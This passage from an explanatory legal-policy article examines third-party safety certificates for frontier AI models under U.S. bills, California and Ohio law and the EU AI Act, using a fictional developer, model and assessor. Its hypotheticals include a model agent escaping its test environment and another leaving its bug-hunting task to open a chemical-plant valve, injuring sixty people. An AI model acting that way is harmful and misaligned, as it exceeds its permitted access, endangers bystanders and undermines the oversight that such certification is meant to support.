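# Challenging and withdrawing third-party safety certificates for AI models

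## What a third-party safety certificate for an AI model is

A third-party safety certificate for an AI model is a signed statement by an outside assessor that the model, or its developer's arrangements for controlling the model's risks, met a stated standard at a stated time. Inspectors of boilers, aircraft and medical devices have signed such statements for generations. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written comparable arrangements for AI. Some cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which several laws define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody has yet tested these arrangements in a serious dispute, so we have to work out from their texts and from older certification systems how a certificate would hold up against an objection or bad news about the model.

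Demand for outside assessment rose during 2026, after AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the same article, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, identified a weakness in this system, which is that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Readers of a certificate should therefore assume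 that the certified company chose and paid whoever signed it, unless the relevant law provides otherwise.

### From application to signature

In the fictional example used here, Larkfield develops a frontier model named Wren, Ostrander Review is a private assessor, and the Model Safety Office is the regulator. The example follows the timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that sets out the procedure in far more detail than California's statutes do. The bill calls a government-licensed assessor an independent verification organization (IVO).

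Ostrander first needs a licence from the Office. It submits a plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that clients carry it out, how it will keep up with the technology, its intended subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Office grants the licence after finding that Ostrander is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

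The bill requires Larkfield to retain an IVO for continuing assessment because it is a "very large frontier developer", one with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. In January Larkfield applies to Ostrander, and they agree that Ostrander will examine Larkfield's frontier AI framework (its written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), the company's governance and monitoring, and the safeguards on its current model, Wren 3.2.

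From February to mid-May, Ostrander's staff read internal records, interview engineers and test Wren. They ask for thirty days with a copy of Wren from which Larkfield has removed the training to refuse dangerous requests. Larkfield grants nine days, in a locked room on its premises. A subcontractor runs the biology tests.

On 1 June Ostrander's lead partner signs the assessment report and sends it to the Office and Larkfield at the same time, as the bill requires. In it, Ostrander makes a favourable finding and recommends one corrective action, which is that Larkfield monitor the Wren agents its own engineers use as closely as it monitors customers' agents. Larkfield has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do about this, and replies on 15 June. Ostrander then has seven days to judge the reply, and on 22 June it signs an opinion that the planned actions are adequate.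 By 1 July Larkfield must send the Office a post-assessment report with the key findings and Ostrander's opinion, and must publish the assessment report with any permitted redactions. Ostrander must issue the next assessment report by 1 December, because the bill requires one at least every six months.

Ostrander's 22 June opinion approves some actions that the developer only "intends to take". No step in the sequence up to 1 July requires anyone to check that the extra monitoring is running, though the regulator may choose to order an additional assessment to check this.

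The FRONTIER Act requires assessment reports, not documents called certificates. A favourable finding in such a report can still count as a certificate, because a licensed outside body has measured a named developer against a legal standard and a responsible individual has signed the result. The Act also treats the finding as standing until circumstances change, because it requires an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation "is no longer valid". An unfavourable report does not count as a certificate, even though the lead partner signs it too, because the signature vouches for the accuracy of the report and the fitness of the assessor whatever the verdict. A developer that advertised a critical report as "certified" would be misrepresenting that signature as approval of its safeguards.

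### The parts of a certificate

Ostrander's certificate has seven parts, and somebody could pick a quarrel with any of them.

| Part | In Ostrander's certificate | A dispute about it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Larkfield's framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation | A Larkfield affiliate runs Wren for a chain of hospitals with its own monitoring team, which Ostrander never met. |
| Version | Wren 3.2 and the framework of 9 January | In July Larkfield lets customers fine-tune Wren. A competitor argues that Ostrander tested a different product. |
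| Standard | Mitigation good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk | An economist shows that Larkfield counted the same benefits twice. |
| Scope | Catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it | Criminals use Wren for thousands of small frauds. Total losses pass $1 billion, but no single incident comes close. |
| Period | 1 December to 15 May | A Wren agent escapes its test environment on 20 May, after the review closed and before the partner signed. |
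| Limits on access | Nine days with the unrestricted copy, thirty requested | A university laboratory needs six weeks to draw out a dangerous capability that Ostrander missed. |
| Signature | The lead partner, for Ostrander | The subcontractor's chief biologist turns out to own Larkfield shares. |

The version is likely to cause the most trouble, because the FRONTIER Act uses the term "substantial modification" in two ways. It defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new fine-tuning capability, a new feature or the release of the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). But in the passage on counting training compute, the term includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. If Larkfield gives Wren another month of reinforcement learning and leaves the interface alone, that is a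 substantial modification for counting compute, but arguably not under the definition. The bill would give the regulator 180 days to write criteria, and it would separately require an IVO to report when "material changes to a frontier model" undo an earlier finding, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The standard is also odd because "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Ostrander could measure the danger correctly and still sign a wrong finding because the benefits were smaller than Larkfield forecast. A model could also grow more dangerous and keep its favourable finding, as long as its benefits grew faster.

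The bill counts only harm from certain kinds of incident, and only when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The frauds in the table would therefore not change the finding.

Limits on access are different because an assessor can disclose them and remain truthful. The bill lets a developer impose security protocols narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and requires the IVO to describe any material limitation in the report. If Ostrander recorded the nine days, the university's discovery shows how little they could support, but it doesn't make the certificate false. Larkfield may have a separate problem, because it must give the assessor timely access to everything reasonably necessary.

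By signing, the lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified, that it is free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment complied with the regulations. The biologist's shares put the statement about conflicts in doubt even if every biology test was sound. Ostrander cannot shift responsibility to its subcontractor. The subcontractor has the same duties on conflicts, but the IVO that retained it remains responsible for the whole report.

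### Test results, audits and licences

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, and some disputes will start there.

Suppose that Ostrander set Wren 200 simulated network intrusions and Wren completed 31. This evaluation result measures one model under stated conditions. Another laboratory can repeat the test and might get 31 or 60. The certificate is a further judgement that 31 is tolerable, given Larkfield's safeguards and the standard in force. An objector can therefore accept every number in the report and still reject that judgement.

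A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it committed to do. The FRONTIER Act would require one every year from each "large frontier developer", a wider class that starts at more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The auditor describes whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, explains material deviations and assesses internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. If Larkfield's framework called for a biology test every two years and Larkfield ran the tests on schedule, it would pass. The regulator's minimum requirements would limit how weak a framework could be, but the IVO would be responsible for assessing adequacy. A company of Larkfield's size would need both reviews, and could pass its compliance audit in the same month that it received a highly critical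 assessment from the IVO.

A licence for a model is government permission that the developer must have before release. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to register and pay a fee before it develops or operates a frontier model, but the developer does not need a favourable finding to release one. The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The same article describes a bill much closer to licensing, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to examine a covered model before release, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it.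 If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

Finally, the assessor's licence concerns Ostrander, not Wren. The Office has found that Ostrander is independent and has a sound plan, but it has made no finding about Larkfield. California's SB 813, whose enacted text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to announce prominently on its website that publishing criteria for assessors is not an endorsement of any AI system or model. An assessor can sign a bad certificate while its licence is in good standing, and it can lose the licence after signing a good one, on grounds that the law lists separately.

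### Certifying a company and certifying a model

Some AI companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly surveillance audits. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for named services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025.

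A certification body checks that the company identifies risks, decides what to do about them, assigns people to do it and reviews the outcome. The standard contains no test that a model must pass, and it sets no limit on how much help with a pathogen a model may give. The certificate can therefore remain valid when the company releases new models, as long as the company puts each one through the same process. A certificate for Wren 3.2 alone would be of little use to a customer once Larkfield replaced that model with Wren 4.

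A safety incident also affects the two kinds of certificate differently. If Wren helps somebody attack a power grid, the attack is direct evidence against a certificate stating that Wren is acceptably safe. The attack by itself proves little against a management-system certificate, because well-run companies also have accidents. An objector would have to show a fault in the process, such as Larkfield skipping its own risk assessment or nobody reading the warnings.

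A certificate under the FRONTIER Act falls between the two. An IVO assesses the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, much as it would assess a management system. But the test it applies compares a model's benefits with its risks, and the provisions on revoking an assessor's licence refer to "models verified by the IVO". The Act does not say which kind of certificate this is, but on the most natural reading Ostrander has certified Larkfield's controls by what they achieve for its frontier models, including Wren. An objector therefore has more grounds for challenge than with an ISO certificate, because a model's failure counts against the finding. The assessor can still reply that one failure does not show that the controls are inadequate.

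### The law in December 2026

California regulates who may audit AI but does not require developers to buy an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, then brought forward some of their deadlines on 18 September through Executive Order N-9-26 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The order gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and until 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor registry (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

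| Instrument | In force or proposed | Voluntary or compulsory | What is assessed | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; IVO criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Voluntary for developers | Risks of an AI system or model | IVOs that the state designates |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration duty starts 1 January 2029 | Compulsory registration for auditors; no duty on developers to order an audit | Internal controls necessary for compliance with state law | Registered auditors |
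| California Executive Order N-9-26 | In force | Binds state agencies | Nothing; sets deadlines and commissioned an expert report | Nobody |
| California expert report, November 2026 | Proposed | Would be compulsory | Compliance with state safety standards, from training to deployment | IVOs with a state licence |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Proposed | Would be compulsory for large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A competent third party without financial ties to the developer |
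| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Proposed | Would be compulsory for very large developers | Adequacy of framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation | IVOs with a federal licence |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls | An external auditor |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Compulsory | Systemic risks of the model | The developer; the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate |
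| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted; main duties start 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Compulsory | Conformity of the system with the Act | The provider in most listed uses; a notified body in some |

The expert report's proposals would change California's position more than anything the state has yet enacted. The report says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and developers should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. State officials might also assign assessors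 to companies, according to CalMatters. Of everything in the report, this would do the most to reduce the soft pressure Saurous described, because Ostrander would no longer depend on Larkfield for its next contract. None of the proposals is law, but the legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, as Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

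Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. She published an outline of the new version on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, a member will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The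 New Congress* (2026), sees interest in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Ostrander's dates of June and July are based on the draft that Trahan is reworking.

Her revision matters most for the states. The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors meant that clause to cover California's SB 53 (the state's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Trahan's November outline would displace only weaker state laws. Larkfield could then need both a federal and a Californian finding, signed under different standards, and the two might conflict.

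The White House accord is less demanding. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies cannot be sued for breaking it, and an auditor's favourable finding under it would have the same standing as a private report.

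Europe has certificates in the strict sense, though not for frontier models as such. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds, but no outside body certifies the result. The Act reserves certificates for high-risk systems, and most providers of those systems assess themselves. Notified bodies, which are private assessors designated by member states, assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices whose own safety law already requires it. Their certificates can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. The later start dates in the table come from an amending law that took effect in July, which *The National Law Review* described that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If Larkfield sold Wren in Europe, Wren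 would have no certificate under the Act, but a company that built a diagnostic device on Wren might well need one.

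## What a certificate proves in court and to a regulator

In August, a Larkfield engineer sets a Wren agent to look for bugs in some network software. The agent gets onto the internet, reaches a chemical plant's control system and opens a valve. The escaping gas injures sixty people, including Ines Calder, who works in the warehouse next door and whose lungs will not fully recover. Larkfield had told Ostrander in June that it would monitor its own engineers' agents more closely, but it hadn't started. Calder sues Larkfield for negligence, and the company's lawyers cite Ostrander's certificate in its defense.

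Without a certificate in the case, Calder would have to show that Larkfield probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure probably caused her injury. A certificate can leave that task as it is, make it harder or make it pointless, depending on its legal effect. That effect can have four strengths, and California's SB 813 gave certificates each of them at some point between March 2025 and its enactment.

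| Strength | What Larkfield must show | What Calder must show | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive proof or immunity | Wren held a certificate when she was hurt | An exception, such as intentional misconduct | March 2025 |
| Rebuttable presumption | Wren held a certificate when she was hurt | Enough contrary evidence to displace the presumption, then the rest of her case | May 2025 |
| Relevant evidence | Nothing, but it may offer the certificate as a sign of care | Lack of care and causation, as in any negligence case | As enacted |
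| No stated effect | Nothing, but it must persuade the judge to admit the certificate | Lack of care and causation, as in any negligence case | January 2026 |

If a certificate is conclusive proof of care, Calder could still bring a claim that doesn't depend on care, such as one that Wren was a defective product, but immunity would block that claim too. The United States has tried something close to immunity with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose catheter had ruptured could not sue under state law over the design of a device to which the Food and Drug Administration had given full premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the agency had cleared through a less demanding process. By the Court's figures, full approval took about 1,200 hours of review and clearance about 20. Both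 decisions depended on the wording of the device statute, so they don't settle the question for AI. The approval that blocked the claim in *Riegel* followed a long review by a government agency, whereas Ostrander is a private firm that Larkfield pays, and it had nine days with the unrestricted model.

The strength of a presumption depends on what it takes to displace it. Under California's Evidence Code, some presumptions disappear once the opponent produces evidence that could support a contrary finding, and the jury then decides as if the presumption had never existed. Others shift the burden of proof, so the opponent has to persuade the jury. Neither kind would hurt Calder's case much if the presumed fact were Larkfield's reasonable care, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove the lack of it. The presumption would matter mainly where another rule would have helped her, for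 example if Larkfield had broken a safety statute and the law therefore presumed negligence. To give a defendant more protection than this, a statute has to raise the standard of proof or narrow the facts that count.

A certificate with no stated effect, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001 or an auditor's finding under the White House accord, is often still used as ordinary evidence. The difference is that Larkfield would first have to argue that it is admissible, and a judge could exclude it as more likely to confuse the jury than to help.

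### How California dropped its shield

The March 2025 text of California's SB 813 made certification an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant win even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The defence covered claims for personal injury and property damage if an assessor had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries", except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis for the 29 April hearing, called this near total immunity and noted that it protected deployers and end users as well as developers. In its example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee also noted that deployers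 would have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them might make their conduct intentional.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a developer with a sound certificate did not need the shield, because courts already let a company argue that it met good industry standards, and that victims should not lose their claims because an assessor's standards were poor. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity objected that the shield would hold even if the Attorney General was already taking action against the assessor and the assessor had begun to decertify the developer. The same wording could also hurt a developer. If Ostrander withdrew Wren's certificate the day before the valve opened, Larkfield would lose the defence even for decisions it made while the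 certificate was in force.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the Attorney General lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the state to build on existing standards bodies. Neither group objected to the shield in the letters that the Judiciary Committee quoted.

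Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that protected only developers. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the text of 1 May presumed that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care until the plaintiff introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary. On the most natural reading, the presumption disappeared once the plaintiff introduced such evidence, so Larkfield would have gained little from it. The word "finds" leaves some doubt, because a judge might have taken it as an instruction to weigh the evidence before the jury heard it.

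McNerney's January 2026 rewrite removed the presumption without replacing it. The committee record explains why the immunity was removed but not why the presumption was. The Senate's floor analysis of 23 January gives no reason either. It omits the presumption from its list of the bill's provisions but still mentions it in a paragraph on court costs repeated from the previous May's analysis. After the rewrite, TechNet objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

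In July, McNerney accepted a group of amendments that included the sentence that became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described the amendments as a response to stakeholder feedback. By then the committee no longer listed the Consumer Attorneys or the coalition as opponents, which suggests that the shield had been their main concern, though the rest of the bill had also changed considerably.

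### What section 8898.4 does

Section 8898.4(b), which GovBuddy reproduces in full, applies when somebody sues over harm from an AI system or model. If an auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter", the fact of the audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is close to what American courts already do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of their competitors had none either. Meeting the accepted standard was evidence of care, but the court could still find the standard too low.

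The section makes the fact that somebody performed an audit relevant, but not everything in the audit report, so Larkfield would still need to get the report's conclusions admitted. The report is an out-of-court statement, and the hearsay rules may keep its conclusions from the jury unless Ostrander's lead partner comes to court to defend them. Calder's lawyer could then ask the partner about the nine days and about who checked that the new monitoring was running.

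It's also unclear which standards section 8898.4(b) covers. Under the July draft, a state commission would have published standards for assessing AI models. The enacted law has no commission. It requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for choosing assessors and to convene working groups for advice on "the identification of standards", but it doesn't clearly require anyone to adopt a standard for models. Until the agency identifies one, Larkfield may have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence instead of the section. I expect most judges would admit the audit anyway.

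The section can also help plaintiffs, because a critical audit is as relevant as a favourable one. If Ostrander had warned in June that nobody was watching the engineers' agents, Calder would want the jury to see it. Passing an audit would not decide the case, and she could not win on the warning alone, since section 8898.4(a) rules out liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard".

Nothing above establishes how a California regulator should treat a certificate. Section 8898.4(b) covers actions that allege harm, so Ostrander's finding would have no stated effect if the Attorney General sued Larkfield for failing to report an incident on time. The finding's weight would depend on whether Ostrander had examined incident reporting.

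### Ohio's presumption and Fathom's proposal

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* goes much further than anything California considered after April 2025. It creates a presumption "against liability" that covers both negligence and product-defect claims and protects both developers and deployers. The presumption applies if a licensed assessor had verified the model at the time of the injury, the injury came from a risk that the assessor was licensed to verify and did verify, and the model fell within any market segment named in the assessor's licence. A certificate for biological risk would therefore be no defence to Calder's claim.

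If the certificate does cover the risk, the plaintiff has to prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, which is a good deal more than "more likely than not". One is that the defendant did something on a list:

- it engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- it obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- it broke a representation to the assessor or a condition of the verification;
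- it kept back newly identified risks or other information that it had to disclose;
- it failed to carry out corrective action that the assessor prescribed.

The other is that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to it for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list. Suppose Larkfield had told Ostrander everything and done all that Ostrander asked, but had still run its agents in a way any competent engineer would call foolish. Calder could prove that beyond doubt and still lose. The Ohio presumption therefore works as an immunity for a careless but candid developer, although the bill and Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, both call it rebuttable. The SAFETY Act of 2002 has a comparable rule. The seller of an anti-terrorism technology reviewed and approved by a federal department keeps its defence unless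 it committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to the government.

Calder has a better chance than most plaintiffs on the August facts. Larkfield promised the extra monitoring and did not start it, which probably breached a representation to Ostrander and may count as a failure to carry out prescribed corrective action. She would still have to prove, to the higher standard, that the monitoring would have caught the agent before it reached the valve.

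The bill was still in its House committee in late July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*. It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it before then.

The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, and one of its staff testified for the Ohio bill. It proposes a voluntary market in which government sets the safety outcomes, licensed assessors work out how to measure them, and companies that pass earn a seal of approval. A state might also offer protection from lawsuits to attract more companies. California has ended up with something close to the version without this protection, while the Ohio bill includes it. Fathom told the Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations could probably qualify as assessors and that it was one of them. On its *Open Letter* page, Fathom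 says it is funded by philanthropists and doesn't accept corporate donations. That addresses the concern about industry money, but not the concern about an assessor helping to define its own role.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially listed technical standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, whether or not an assessor has certified its system. A regulator who disagrees has to show where the system falls short. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. At the European Commission's request, the European standards bodies turn these into detailed standards, known as harmonised standards, and the Commission lists the ones it accepts in the EU's *Official Journal*.

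Some products cannot lawfully be sold without a certificate from a notified body. Most providers of high-risk systems don't need one, because they can follow the harmonised standards, assess themselves and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they apply those standards in full. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, which checks the system directly against the Act's requirements. The resulting certificate carries no presumption under the Act, though the EU's market surveillance regulation requires authorities to take "due account" of certificates from accredited bodies. For a regulator, such a certificate is therefore evidence to weigh, roughly like an audit in a California court.

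The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only meeting the standard gives the developer a presumption of conformity.

In Europe, injured people can claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective, but complying with them is not a general defence. However, if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court presumes that it was defective.

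### Would developers volunteer without a shield?

The argument for giving a certificate strong legal effect is that the protection gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny they would otherwise avoid. Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary. Larkfield pays for it, opens its records to outsiders and may receive a report of its own faults that a plaintiff can later read to a jury. If the certificate brings no legal benefit, a cautious general counsel might advise against commissioning one. Fathom defended the scheme partly as a way of aligning business incentives with safety, and the law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification under the March 2025 text could be a "strategic asset".

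The argument that developers need a legal shield before they will accept assessment is reasonable, but it applies only to voluntary schemes. The FRONTIER Act would compel the largest developers to undergo assessment, so they would need no incentive. The coalition that opposed the shield made much the same point in 2025 when it urged California to regulate AI like other dangerous products. There is also evidence that developers will accept some assessment without legal protection. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, presumably because customers ask for them, and the Judiciary Committee thought that the trust of consumers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. That evidence is limited, because an audit of management processes is much less intrusive than letting an outsider attack an unrestricted model.

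Calder's situation is an argument against giving a certificate strong effect in court. She had no part in the certification, could not object to it, and never agreed that Ostrander's opinion should settle her rights. Under the March 2025 text, she would bear the loss from Ostrander's mistake, while Ostrander would at worst lose its designation. The committee added that assessors competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and that a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers.

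A rebuttable presumption is the obvious compromise, but Larkfield values one only to the extent that it defeats claims like Calder's. California's May 2025 version was so easy to rebut that it would have done little harm to victims and given developers little reason to volunteer. Ohio's would give developers a real reason to volunteer because most plaintiffs could not rebut it.

Unequal access to evidence makes the imbalance worse. Almost everything on Ohio's list happens between the developer and the assessor, in meetings and files that outsiders never see. Calder can read the published report, with its redactions. If her case survives Larkfield's first attempt to have it dismissed, she can demand internal documents and subpoena Ostrander's records, though Larkfield will claim that many of them are trade secrets. The logs will show whether the monitoring was switched on in August. But if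 she claimed that Ostrander had missed a dangerous capability, she would need experts, computing power and weeks with the unrestricted model, although Larkfield gave even its own assessor only nine days.

The records are also available only if the assessor has kept them. Early versions of SB 813 required assessors to keep documents about their work for ten years. The enacted law requires them to keep for five years any information they redact from their annual reports to the state. It has no equivalent rule for individual audit files, although an assessor that fails to maintain adequate documentation risks losing its designation.

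A legislature could tie the benefit to disclosure. Larkfield would get the presumption only if it gave Calder's lawyers the unredacted report, Ostrander's test records and its own correspondence with Ostrander, under a confidentiality order where necessary. The EU's directive is tougher. Under it, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Neither the May 2025 text nor the Ohio bill has a disclosure condition. With one, an ordinary presumption would be tolerable, but Ohio's would still be too strong, because disclosure doesn't help a plaintiff whose best evidence shows carelessness that the bill doesn't count.

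### Claiming to be certified after the certificate has gone

If Ostrander withdraws its finding on 10 September and Larkfield's sales page still describes Wren as "independently certified" in October, that description is false, and Larkfield can be liable for it even if Wren is safe.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which the Commission defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. In 2014, twelve companies, including BitTorrent and the Atlanta Falcons football club, settled charges that they had claimed to hold current certification under Safe Harbor, a scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, after letting it lapse. The Commission noted that the charges did not necessarily mean that the companies had broken the scheme's privacy rules. Later that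 year it charged TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, with failing in more than 1,000 cases to carry out the yearly rechecks it had promised. An assessor that leaves its seal on a client's website without doing the follow-up work could face a similar charge.

State and European law are more explicit about false claims of certification. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits misrepresenting the "certification of goods or services" and lets consumers sue. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders outright from claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't, or when they don't comply with the terms of the approval.

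A true statement can also mislead. "Certified in June 2026" remains accurate after the withdrawal, but most readers would assume the certificate is still in force. Larkfield could also mislead readers by using Wren 3.2's certificate to advertise Wren 4, or by shortening a finding about catastrophic risk to "certified safe". "Approved by the State of California" would be false from the start, because SB 813 disclaims any endorsement of a model. The safest wording gives the version, scope and date, and Larkfield should correct it or take it down the day the certificate's status changes.

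These laws mainly protect people who relied on the claim, such as a hospital chain that chose Wren because of the seal. Calder never saw the sales page. She could show it to a jury as evidence of how Larkfield behaved, but her case would still depend on proving what went wrong in August.

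## When a certificate becomes final

Ohio's bill would protect Larkfield only if Wren's certificate was valid on the day the gas escaped, so a court would have to determine its status that day. A certificate takes effect when the developer can start to rely on it. It becomes final once anyone who wants to cancel it must prove one of a few limited grounds, such as fraud. It expires when its term runs out, even if nothing was ever wrong with it.

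A certificate can take effect well before it becomes final. Suppose the Office lets Larkfield rely on Ostrander's finding from 1 June but keeps the power, until 1 July, to cancel the certificate for any error. The certificate is provisional for those thirty days. A hospital chain that signs up for Wren on 10 June is buying a certified model, but it takes the risk that the Office will cancel the certificate by the end of the month.

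Lawmakers can arrange these dates in at least five ways. The table applies each of them to Ostrander's finding of 1 June 2026.

| Design | Takes effect | Becomes final | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final on signature | 1 June | 1 June | When Larkfield replaces Wren 3.2 |
| Provisional until a challenge period closes | 1 June | 1 July, if the period is 30 days | When Larkfield replaces Wren 3.2 |
| Conditional on later tests | 1 June | When Wren passes the last test | When Wren fails a test, or Larkfield replaces it |
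| Fixed term | 1 June | Whenever the law provides, if at all | June 2030, if the term is four years |
| Continuous assessment | 1 June | Never | When a new report replaces it or its assumptions fail |

A law can also combine them, for example by giving a four-year certificate a challenge period of 30 days.

Any law with a provisional stage has to decide whether cancelling a certificate also applies to the time before the cancellation. Say the challenge period is 90 days, and the Office cancels Wren's certificate on 28 August, after the accident at the chemical plant. If the cancellation applies only from that date, Wren was certified when the gas injured Calder, and Larkfield could still claim Ohio's presumption. Backdating the cancellation to 1 June would remove that presumption, but it would be hard on the hospital chain, which relied on the certificate in good faith and may have promised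 its own insurers that it used only certified models. The fairest rule would probably backdate the cancellation for Larkfield but not for customers.

### Final on signature

Commercial arbitration comes close to this design. Two companies in a dispute hire a private arbitrator, who generally can't reconsider the merits once she signs her award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the losing side has three months to ask a court to set the award aside for reasons such as fraud, evident partiality, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. An honest mistake about the facts isn't enough. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that companies relying on the Act can't add grounds by contract.

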